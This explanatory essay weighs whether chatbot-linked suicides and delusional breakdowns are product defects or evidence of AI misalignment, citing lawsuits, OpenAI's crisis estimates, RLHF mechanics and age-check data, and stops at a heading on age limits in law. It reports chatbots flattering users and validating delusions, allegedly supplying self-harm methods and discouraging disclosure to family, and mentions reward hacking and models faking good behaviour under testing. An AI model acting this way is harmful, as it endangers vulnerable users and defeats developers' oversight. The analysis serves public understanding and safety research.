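# Chatbot suicides and breakdowns: product defects or evidence about AI alignment?

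## What happened and how chatbots are trained

A chatbot is a computer program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. Modern chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from a huge collection of existing text. Some users have died by suicide or lost touch with reality after long conversations with these programs, and some families have sued the companies. A crisis case is a suicide, suicide attempt, act of violence, or psychotic or delusional episode linked to a user's chatbot conversations.

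People disagree about whether the companies in these cases sold a badly designed consumer product or failed to train the chatbots to behave as intended. On the product-safety view, the remedies are the same as for other unsafe products (safeguards, age limits, liability), and the cases reveal little about more capable AI systems. The other view draws on AI research, where a system is called aligned if it behaves as its developers intend. For example, a model that answers a frightened, delusional user kindly without agreeing with the delusion, as its developers wanted, is aligned in that respect. A model that endorses suicidal users' despair, when its developers trained it to steer them towards help, is misaligned. On the alignment view, the crisis cases are examples of misalignment, and the same failure will carry over to more capable systems.

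### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. He had been using Character.AI, a companion service whose chatbots play friends, partners and fictional people, and had grown attached to a character named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The lawsuit filed by his mother, Megan Garcia, includes a screenshot of his last exchange with the character, in which he said he was coming home to her (Central Florida Public Media, 2024). In the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Garcia recalls that in the months before his death he left the basketball team, his grades fell, and neither a tutor nor a therapist seemed to help. She learned of the chatbot only after he died. She claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) that the company knew its product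 would harm children and marketed it to them anyway. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) blamed the chatbots' human-like manner, their constant validation and their memory for personal details. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in May 2025, and the parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Legal Newsline could report few details of the settlement.

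Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), their lawyers quote his ChatGPT conversations, starting in September 2024 with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing about anxiety and numbness. According to figures from the suit reported by Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. They also allege that OpenAI could have cut these conversations off, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by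 Suicide*). OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that Raine broke the terms of use and deliberately bypassed the safety filters, and that ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times (The Decoder).

OpenAI also contends that the parents quoted selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to PC Gamer, so outsiders can read the worst passages but cannot tell how typical they were. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but complain that it then went on discussing suicide. The two sides are closer on this point than on OpenAI's intentions. The parents' lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", which places the fault in what OpenAI intended. An OpenAI developer, quoted by The Decoder, called GPT-4o, the model Raine used, "insufficiently aligned" in its dealings with users, which implies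 that the model did not behave as OpenAI intended.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often these cases occur. By April 2026, reporters at The Observer had found at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm, and a support group, The Human Line, had collected 376 more from people who came forward themselves. Both counts appear in *AI Psychosis* (2026), the Pulitzer Center's republication of The Observer's investigation.

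The companies can see far more. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It gave only percentages, which Platformer converted into numbers of people using the figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
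| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (this figure also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, and that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results for something this rare. Its footnote also mentions false positives, which can outnumber true ones when a condition is rare. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is sick. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for the real figures, because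 the company has not disclosed how it detects such conversations. The Observer found that even members of OpenAI's own wellbeing council did not know how it had reached the psychosis figure. The true figures could also be higher than the estimates, because a detector misses some people.

The percentages also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer compared them with the 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, according to the National Alliance on Mental Illness. Any service with hundreds of millions of people using it would have many users in crisis. The estimates indicate how often such people use ChatGPT, and therefore how much its replies matter.

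Newer figures mostly measure chatbot use rather than signs of crisis among users. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning, but the shares may well have changed. A JAMA Pediatrics survey of 1,009 young Americans, summarised in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), estimated that 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025. Of those, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful.

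Press reports often use the phrase "AI psychosis" for cases in which users lose touch with reality. Neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the DSM and the ICD, lists it as a diagnosis. The label is also imprecise, since psychosis covers more than delusions and a person can hold a false belief about a chatbot without being psychotic. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues use the term "AI-associated delusions" instead. Some users become convinced that the chatbot is conscious, others that they have made a great scientific discovery or that the company behind it is watching them. Pollak and colleagues describe a common course in which users start with practical questions, grow to trust the chatbot, and then move to personal or philosophical talk, where it validates whatever they propose.

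### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour in several stages, starting with pretraining. They take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and feed it text from books, websites, forums and other sources. For each position in the text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the real next token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting network continues whatever text it receives in the same style and mood, whether that is a love scene or a despairing diary. At this stage it has no settled character and no tendency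 to help anyone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns this text-continuer into an assistant. Developers usually begin with examples of good replies. OpenAI, for instance, had clinicians write ideal answers to mental-health messages. Then people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

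1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The second term stops the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets how strongly.

This formula accounts for truth and the user's welfare only as far as the raters noticed and rewarded them. People tend to like agreement, so RLHF can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The Observer gives an example from GPT-4o after an April 2025 update that OpenAI soon withdrew. When a user described stopping medication and leaving their family, the reply began "good for you for standing up for yourself". Raters also typically judge one reply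 or a short exchange, whereas Raine's conversations ran to thousands of chats over seven months. A reply that looks warm and reasonable on its own can do harm when it follows hundreds of similar ones.

Developers of the strongest models add reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming job many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the steps behind the successful attempts more likely. The checks don't depend on anyone's taste, but they can still be wrong. Reward hacking is earning a high training or test score in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to make a faulty program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Many alignment researchers see sycophancy as the same fault with a human scorer, because flattery earns the high ratings that were meant for good advice.

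The steps described so far change the model's weights, which determine its disposition, meaning how it tends to behave before any outside safeguard acts. A system prompt shapes the model's behavior without changing the weights. It is text that the company or a character's creator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, giving the model a name, a tone and some rules. Because the model continues whatever text it receives, a few paragraphs can make the same weights answer as a homework tutor or a fictional queen. Memory, which both Garcia and the Raines count among the harmful features, usually works in a similar way. The software stores notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations.

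Guardrails come last. They are safeguards outside the model's weights, such as filters, crisis-line messages and session limits. In October 2025 OpenAI expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks, and routed sensitive conversations to safer models. It retrained its default model at the same time, so it was working on both the model's disposition and the safeguards around it. Guardrails depend on detecting when to act, which can be hard. A filter that searches for words about suicide would miss Setzer's message about coming home.

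A company can build a chatbot without doing every stage of training itself. Garcia's lawyers, citing press reports, write that Character.AI first trained its own model and used its users' conversations to train it further. After a licensing deal with Google in August 2024, it switched to post-training (the stages after pretraining) models that other developers had released, such as Meta's Llama.

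### Which stages also build agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on computers. For example, an agent asked to repair a program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Developers often build agents on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. GPT-4o was a frontier model when OpenAI launched it in May 2024. The same product can include both a chatbot and agents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, inside ChatGPT in October 2026.

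Agents are built with the same five layers. Pretraining is the same, and RLHF still shapes how the model treats instructions and the people who give them. The system prompt also lists tools and what the agent may do with them, and the guardrails include permissions and monitors that can block an action. The main difference is that a much larger share of an agent's training uses tasks that a program can check, whereas a companion chatbot may have had very little of this training. Software tests reward working code rather than flattery, so proponents of the product-safety view have a reason to doubt that a chatbot's sycophancy reveals much about agents. Proponents of the alignment view answer that a model can game tests just as it can game raters.

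## The two readings of the cases and what each predicts

No single author defends the whole product-safety view. Its premises come from plaintiffs' lawyers, an advocacy group and two academic critics of the AI industry. They agree on most of the premises but not on the last, which is that the cases reveal little about AI agents.

### The product-safety view

The product-defect reading starts from the claim that a chatbot is a consumer product and that the company selling it is responsible for the harm it does. The Raines sued under product liability law, and a California court has since grouped suits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI issued a statement that included the phrase "As the world adapts to this new technology". In *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?*, Muldowney and Bender (2025) object that this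 phrase makes ChatGPT sound like a natural phenomenon rather than a set of design choices OpenAI made. Amandeep Jutla's letter to a clinical journal, titled *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, makes a similar complaint about psychiatrists who want to teach users more about AI.

If the chatbot is a product, the harm should follow from features that somebody chose. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* lists a memory that stores personal details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, replies that invite another reply, and constant availability. OpenAI switched memory on by default, and Raine left it on. By the end, he and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day. Camille Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, served as a technical expert on both the Garcia and Raine cases. In *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous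 Products on Millions* (2025), she points out that ChatGPT could have just answered Raine's homework questions, but OpenAI designed it to ask follow-up questions and keep him talking. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) uses the same theory, alleging that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement".

The Raines' lawyers have more specific evidence in OpenAI's written rules. From July 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Under its mental health guidance, the model was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation". The lawyers see this as trading safety for engagement. I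 find it hard to call the old rule safe, though, since a flat "I can't answer that" offers nothing to a person in crisis. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025, after which Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. His distress was deepening over the same weeks, so we can't tell from his record alone whether the rule change caused the rise.

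Carlton shares the Raines' view that a company able to refuse requests for copyrighted books could have stopped these conversations. The lawyers add that ChatGPT refused when Raine asked for an image of a public figure. Carlton concludes that "the technology to prevent these horrific incidents already exists". But a request for a whole book can be recognized from one message, whereas despair can build over weeks in messages that each look harmless. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The lawyers cite OpenAI test results that fit this. GPT-4o had a 100% success rate on self-harm instructions when tested with single questions and 73.5% when later tested with longer dialogues, though the later questions may also have been harder.

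This admission helps both sides. It shows that OpenAI sold a product with a weakness it knew about, as the lawyers argue, but also that the weakness was in the trained behaviour itself, so OpenAI could not have fixed it by changing a setting. A filter outside the model might still have worked in Raine's case, because OpenAI's systems had already flagged hundreds of his messages and, the lawyers allege, never stopped a conversation.

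Carlton proposes familiar remedies: usage limits, human-like features off by default, and redirection to human help. The Raines want a court to order safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Designing these measures doesn't require a theory of machine goals.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* together, come closest to holding that the cases reveal nothing about more capable systems. Stephen Marche, reviewing their book in the *New York Times*, wrote that no mechanical object had ever before talked somebody into suicide, and called this "an extraordinary new power". Hanna replied that by this standard student loans are an incredible innovation. Bender calls a chatbot a "synthetic text extruding machine", a description that makes it hard to think of a chatbot as having goals. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term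 AI covers unrelated technologies, such as chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins, and that lumping them together is part of the marketing. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about a protein model from a chatbot, but a poor reason to separate chatbots from agents, which often run on the same language model.

The plaintiffs' side does not go as far as Bender and Hanna. Carlton blames flaws in how the whole industry designs chatbots and warns that schools and clinics could adopt the same model that Raine used. The Raines' lawyers spend several paragraphs on the resignations of senior safety researchers, including a leader of OpenAI's team for preventing catastrophic harm from AI.

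### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society at the pace of earlier technologies. They separate everyday misalignment, such as a chatbot's toxic replies, from misalignment that causes a catastrophe. They call the catastrophic kind speculative, mainly because organisations test a system on less critical work before trusting it with important decisions. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

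The crisis cases partly test this argument, with mixed results. GPT-4o passed OpenAI's early tests and then misbehaved in ordinary use. OpenAI withdrew one update within days but did not retire the model. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored the older model for paying users, as the consumer group Public Citizen notes. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company choosing an agent to run its accounts would check it more carefully than a teenager checks a chatbot, and that nobody had put GPT-4o in charge of anything critical.

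*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, discusses the crisis cases directly. It describes "AI psychosis" as a harmful effect of sycophancy that surprised most observers, much as cars and social media had social effects that few people predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' claim that the harm was foreseeable. The guide recommends resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to harms nobody predicted, and argues that many of the limits on AI should lie outside the AI system.

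Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the crisis cases as evidence of misalignment. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for the magazine Asterisk in November 2025 with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI quickly surpassing humans, states that alignment is unsolved in current systems. It adds that AIs will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from many alignment researchers over how much safety depends on fixing this. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still counts alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part.

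### The alignment view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for the alignment view in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The crisis cases matter to them because chatbots feed people's delusions "while seeming to know better", and because developers have tried hard to stop it. They do not argue that small harms today foretell larger ones, and they acknowledge that chatbots also do a lot of good.

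They use "know better" to mean that a chatbot can explain the right behaviour. If asked whether to flatter someone who is losing touch with reality, ChatGPT will explain why not. But when a real conversation drifts towards secret missions or impossible inventions, it tells the user how brilliant they are. Their main example is Allan Brooks, who fell into a delusion while talking to one chatbot and got out of it partly by asking a second one. The second chatbot, which had taken no part in the conversation, quickly recognised that the first one's claims were baseless. When *New York Times* journalists then tested the second chatbot, it slipped into the same behaviour as the first.

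Yudkowsky and Soares see a local push towards flattery in chatbots, with no long-term plan to drive people mad. They point out that when ChatGPT wins over a hedge fund manager, it does not persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. On this point they are close to Bender and Hanna, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect the push to become dangerous in a more capable system.

One objection is that ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users at the time, and about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, so many of these users might have broken down anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment about a man called John. He agrees that it is wrong to inflame psychosis, and that calling a friend on the edge of psychosis a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. Yet he often says this to such friends. Yudkowsky and Soares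 argue that nobody should give John great power, however fragile his friends were and however much he helps other people.

The example removes the need to prove causation. A court has to decide whether ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and OpenAI contends that it did not. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that Raine had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT. That history could decide a lawsuit, but John's conduct is bad whether or not his friends would have fallen ill without him.

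The example does not show how far John's bad conduct extends. A human John might flatter his friends and still keep honest accounts for his employer. We also assume that what John professes and what he does come from one mind, which may not be true of a model. Its answer to an abstract question and its thousandth reply in an intimate chat continue two very different texts, and there may be no single conviction behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since their argument is about whether to trust John with power, whatever the reason for his behaviour. But the story of John does not show whether an agent's faults in emotional conversations also appear in its work, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to trust it with software or money.

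Their other main claim is that developers tried to end the behaviour and failed. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and later said the update had validated doubts and fuelled anger "in ways that were not intended". By 28 April it had replaced a system prompt instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. It then changed its training too. When it launched GPT-5 in August, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people could still easily get chatbots to feed delusions in July, and that ChatGPT was still obsequious on 19 August.

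I think this is their weakest evidence. Cutting a fault by more than half in only four months is real progress, and the evidence cannot show how later models behave. But a test made of provocative prompts may miss what happens hundreds of messages into a conversation, where OpenAI itself said its safeguards were weakest.

Not all alignment researchers see current models as Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", though he expects the problem to stay difficult. They disagree partly about whether to judge a model by its usual behaviour or its worst. Yudkowsky and Soares think that good average behaviour should not reassure anyone when the worst behaviour is like that in John's case.

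### Did OpenAI choose this behaviour?

Brooks also sued OpenAI. In the *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers allege that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that it would cause depression and psychosis in some users. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, cite his breakdown as evidence of behaviour that "no developer intended". If the lawyers are right, ChatGPT did roughly what its makers wanted, and the case is weaker evidence that training produces unintended behaviour. The allegation of deliberate design is much weaker if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Companies may even use the alignment view in their defence. A commentary in the National Law Review predicts developers will argue that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming.

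The Raine case suggests that each reading is right about part of the behaviour. OpenAI chose to give GPT-4o memory and a warm manner, and its Model Spec told the model to stay in conversations about suicide. When GPT-4o kept talking to Raine about suicide, it was following its instructions. But OpenAI had also told it not to encourage or enable self-harm. If, as his parents allege, it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, it broke that rule. Crisis-line volunteers routinely stay with callers without encouraging suicide, so the lawyers go too far in calling the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction". If GPT-4o could stay in the conversation but not avoid encouraging suicide, it had not learned what OpenAI wanted to teach it.

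Flattery is harder to classify. The writer Jasmine Sun argued on jasmi.news in May 2025 that sycophancy is an alignment problem, "but not at the model level". Companies test product changes and ship the ones that raise numbers such as thumbs-up ratings, so Sun thought a flattering chatbot was inevitable. OpenAI was able to make GPT-4o less obsequious and did so, and Sun saw the real conflict as one between safety and product goals. On this account, OpenAI could have produced a flattering chatbot by pursuing high ratings, even if nobody there wanted flattery. Many alignment researchers would still call that an alignment failure. A plaintiff's lawyer would reply that after a decade of social media, the company should have foreseen the flattery.

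OpenAI's knowledge also changed over time. The Raines' lawyers quote its admission that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT evolves, which sounds more like an oversight than a plan. OpenAI said the flattery in one update was unintended, but that update came out two weeks after Raine died, so the statement does not settle what the company intended for the version he used. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) reports that his lawyers expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o. By August 2025 OpenAI could hardly claim not to know about the sycophancy. It wrote that reducing it sometimes reduces user satisfaction, and then it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Harm from GPT-4o after that is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about surprises in training.

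### What would count against the alignment view

Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to reduce these cases eventually. They write that they "would not be surprised to see the issue mostly solved", because current techniques are good at suppressing visible symptoms. After that they expect a game of whack-a-mole, in which companies fix one odd behaviour and another appears. This makes their view hard to test. If failed repairs count in its favour, then successful repairs have to count against it, at least a little. The rule for updating on evidence shows how much:

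new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the alignment view is right) / (chance of the result if the product-safety view is right).

Suppose the chance that companies will mostly fix the problem within a few years is 70% if the alignment view is right and 90% if the product-safety view is right. These numbers are invented. A fix would multiply the odds in favour of the alignment view by 70/90, or about 0.78, and a failure to fix it would multiply them by 30/10, or 3. So a fall in crisis cases would count against the alignment view, but only weakly.

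Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on vague theory and long parables instead of evidence. They are not neutral, since their essay answers critics who think Mechanize's work will destroy the world. The charge does not fit most of *AI-Induced Psychosis*, which cites real conversations, dates and OpenAI's own figures. It does fit the forecast that any repair will only hide the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a clever enough model might fake the behaviour engineers are looking for, in which case even good behaviour would prove little.

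A better test would check whether a fix carries over to new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the training available to companies will reach the root of the problem. Developers could train a model not to flatter users who have delusions, then test it in settings left out of the training, such as judging a hopeless business plan or working as an agent that has to tell a manager a project has failed. If the model became more honest everywhere, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whereas improvement only in conversations about delusions would match their prediction. The model must also be unable to tell that it is being tested.

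Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, makes a different forecast in *abramdemski's Shortform*. He writes that the newest AIs seem less inclined to draw people into delusions, but are probably better at it when they are inclined to. If he is right, the number of cases could fall while the worst ones become more severe, so counting cases alone could make the problem look smaller than it is.

### Where the predictions differ

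The two views lead to different expectations on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Would age limits have prevented most of the cases? The Raines' lawyers stress that teenagers struggle with impulse control and with recognising manipulation. If youth is a large part of the cause, most victims should be minors. If the fault lies mainly in the model's replies, there should be many adults among them, including some with no history of mental illness.
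- Do the failures depend on the size of the model? If they come from cheap engineering, they should cluster in companion chatbots that run on small models and become rare in the leading assistants. On the alignment view, greater capability does not cure them, so large models should also fail, especially in long conversations.
- Do flattery and reward hacking have a common cause? Proponents of the alignment view expect that training a model to do one will sometimes make it do the other, and that some repairs will reduce both. If flattery is only a matter of product style, a model's flattery should reveal nothing about whether it cheats on programming tasks.
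- Are guardrails enough? On the product-safety view, filters, session limits and referrals to human help should prevent most of the harm even if the model's weights stay the same. On the alignment view, they will catch the patterns that their designers foresaw and miss new ones, because the model's disposition has not changed.

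## What the case records show about age limits

Seven lawsuits allow a rough check of whether age limits would have prevented most of the crisis cases. On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, which had earlier brought Garcia's case against Character.AI, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on behalf of seven people or their families. The histories below are allegations, mostly from the Social Media Victims Law Center's (2025) account to the press.

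| Person | Age | First used ChatGPT for | Alleged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Schoolwork and everyday questions | Died by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Coursework, career planning, recipes | Died by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Sports, or help with anxiety (accounts differ) | Died by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Coding and physics | Mania and psychosis, hospital care |
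| Hannah Madden | 32 | Writing and translation | Spiritual delusions, bankruptcy and eviction |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Recipes and emails | Delusion of a mathematical breakthrough |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Planning a nature sanctuary | Delusions, hospital care, then death by suicide |

If OpenAI had run an age check that never mistook a child for an adult, it would have caught only Lacey, one of the seven people and one of the four who died. Counting Raine, whose parents had sued that August, it would have caught two of eight. Even then, it would not necessarily have saved them, because an age check only moves a teenager to a different version of the product or off it.

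The Center for Humane Technology, Carlton's organisation, concluded from the seven suits that age gating is a "surface-level" measure and that chatbots need design changes for everyone. It also notes that Shamblin, Enneking and Irwin had all used ChatGPT since 2023, and that the tone of its replies changed when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The lawyers quote an early exchange in which Shamblin casually asked how it was going and ChatGPT answered that it was a computer program without feelings. Later it used slang and endearments. The men had barely aged in between, so the model is a more likely explanation for what happened to them than their age. But they had also had months to build up trust, and the records aren't enough to separate the effect of a warmer model from the effect of longer use.

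### Adults and minors in later cases

Later cases also involve adults, and chatbots other than ChatGPT. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, about two months after he began using Google's Gemini for writing, shopping and travel plans. His family's lawyers allege that Gemini posed as his sentient wife, sent him on "missions", including one to cause an accident at Miami International Airport, and encouraged his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*.

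The Observer's investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker with no history of psychosis. He started asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, about ways to earn money at home. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act in April 2025. In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Three months later Tech Justice Law (2026) filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering and allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

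The record still includes minors. On the same day, Tech Justice Law also sued over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. A British inquest heard the case of Luca Cella Walker, who was 16. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes*). Character.AI has settled several families' suits over harm to minors. An age check would probably have reached a larger share of Character.AI's known victims than of ChatGPT's.

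Age seems to matter more for some kinds of harm than others. Lacey, Shamblin and Enneking, aged 17 to 26, confided suicidal thoughts, and their lawyers do not describe elaborate delusions. Irwin, Madden, Brooks and Ceccanti, aged 30 to 48, came to believe in discoveries or cosmic identities. Raine and Walker fit the younger group, and Gavalas and Jim fit the older one. An age limit of 18 would have affected some of the suicide cases and almost none of the delusional ones. There are very few cases, though, and some of this age difference would exist without chatbots, because psychotic disorders usually begin between the late teens and the thirties.

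### How services check age

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can type a false one. A document check is harder to get around. The user sends the company or a contractor an identity card, or a live photograph to compare with one. But the company can't know in advance which users are children, so every adult has to do this too, and the company or contractor then holds proof of identity for people who may be telling the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages.

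Age estimation software predicts whether users are under 18 from their behaviour, such as the subjects they raise and how they write, instead of asking them. The company chooses how sure the software must be before it acts. In an invented example with 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, a cautious setting might catch 95 of the minors but also treat 180 of the 900 adults as children. A lenient setting might misclassify only 18 adults but miss 30 minors. The company has a commercial reason to prefer the lenient setting, since the misclassified adults are customers who will complain. These adults also need a way to prove their age, which means asking for identity documents again.

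Age estimation should work best on the people in these cases. A single question gives a detector little evidence of age, but Raine was sending ChatGPT hundreds of messages a day and had first used it for geometry homework. Lacey also used it for schoolwork.

Parental controls leave it to parents to link their account to their child's and set limits, and parents may then receive alerts. The controls work only if parents think there is something to guard against. Habib's father told The San Francisco Focal (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026) that the family had felt their son was "totally safe". Garcia learned of her son's chatbot only after he died.

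A ban on minors is the strictest policy, but it still relies on one of these checks to identify them. Character.AI moved towards a ban in steps. After Garcia sued, it built a more restrictive model for users under 18 and added parental monitoring. It then announced that from 25 November 2025 minors could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still make stories and videos.

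OpenAI kept its teenage users. It announced parental controls and age prediction after the Raines sued, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the rollout covers every under-18 that OpenAI "can detect", so how well it protects teenagers depends on how many OpenAI fails to detect.

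It is easier to test whether the protections work once a teenager is enrolled. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports tests of more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But testers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and the parents received no alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that one tester posed as a 13-year-old who had hurt herself and talked about it for 15 minutes, and that other testers continued for up to an hour. Fowler worked on the same tests, so the two reports are one piece of evidence. The testers also used new accounts, and a system that draws on a user's history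 might do better with a real teenager's account. Even so, the testers' statements were explicit and ought to have been the easiest to catch.

The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is fixed. The institute also found that some protections had got worse with the new mode.

Parental alerts also do not help adults such as Enneking, who was 26. His lawyers allege that he asked ChatGPT what would make its human reviewers report a conversation, then described his plans in detail, hoping somebody would step in, but nobody did.

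### Age limits in law

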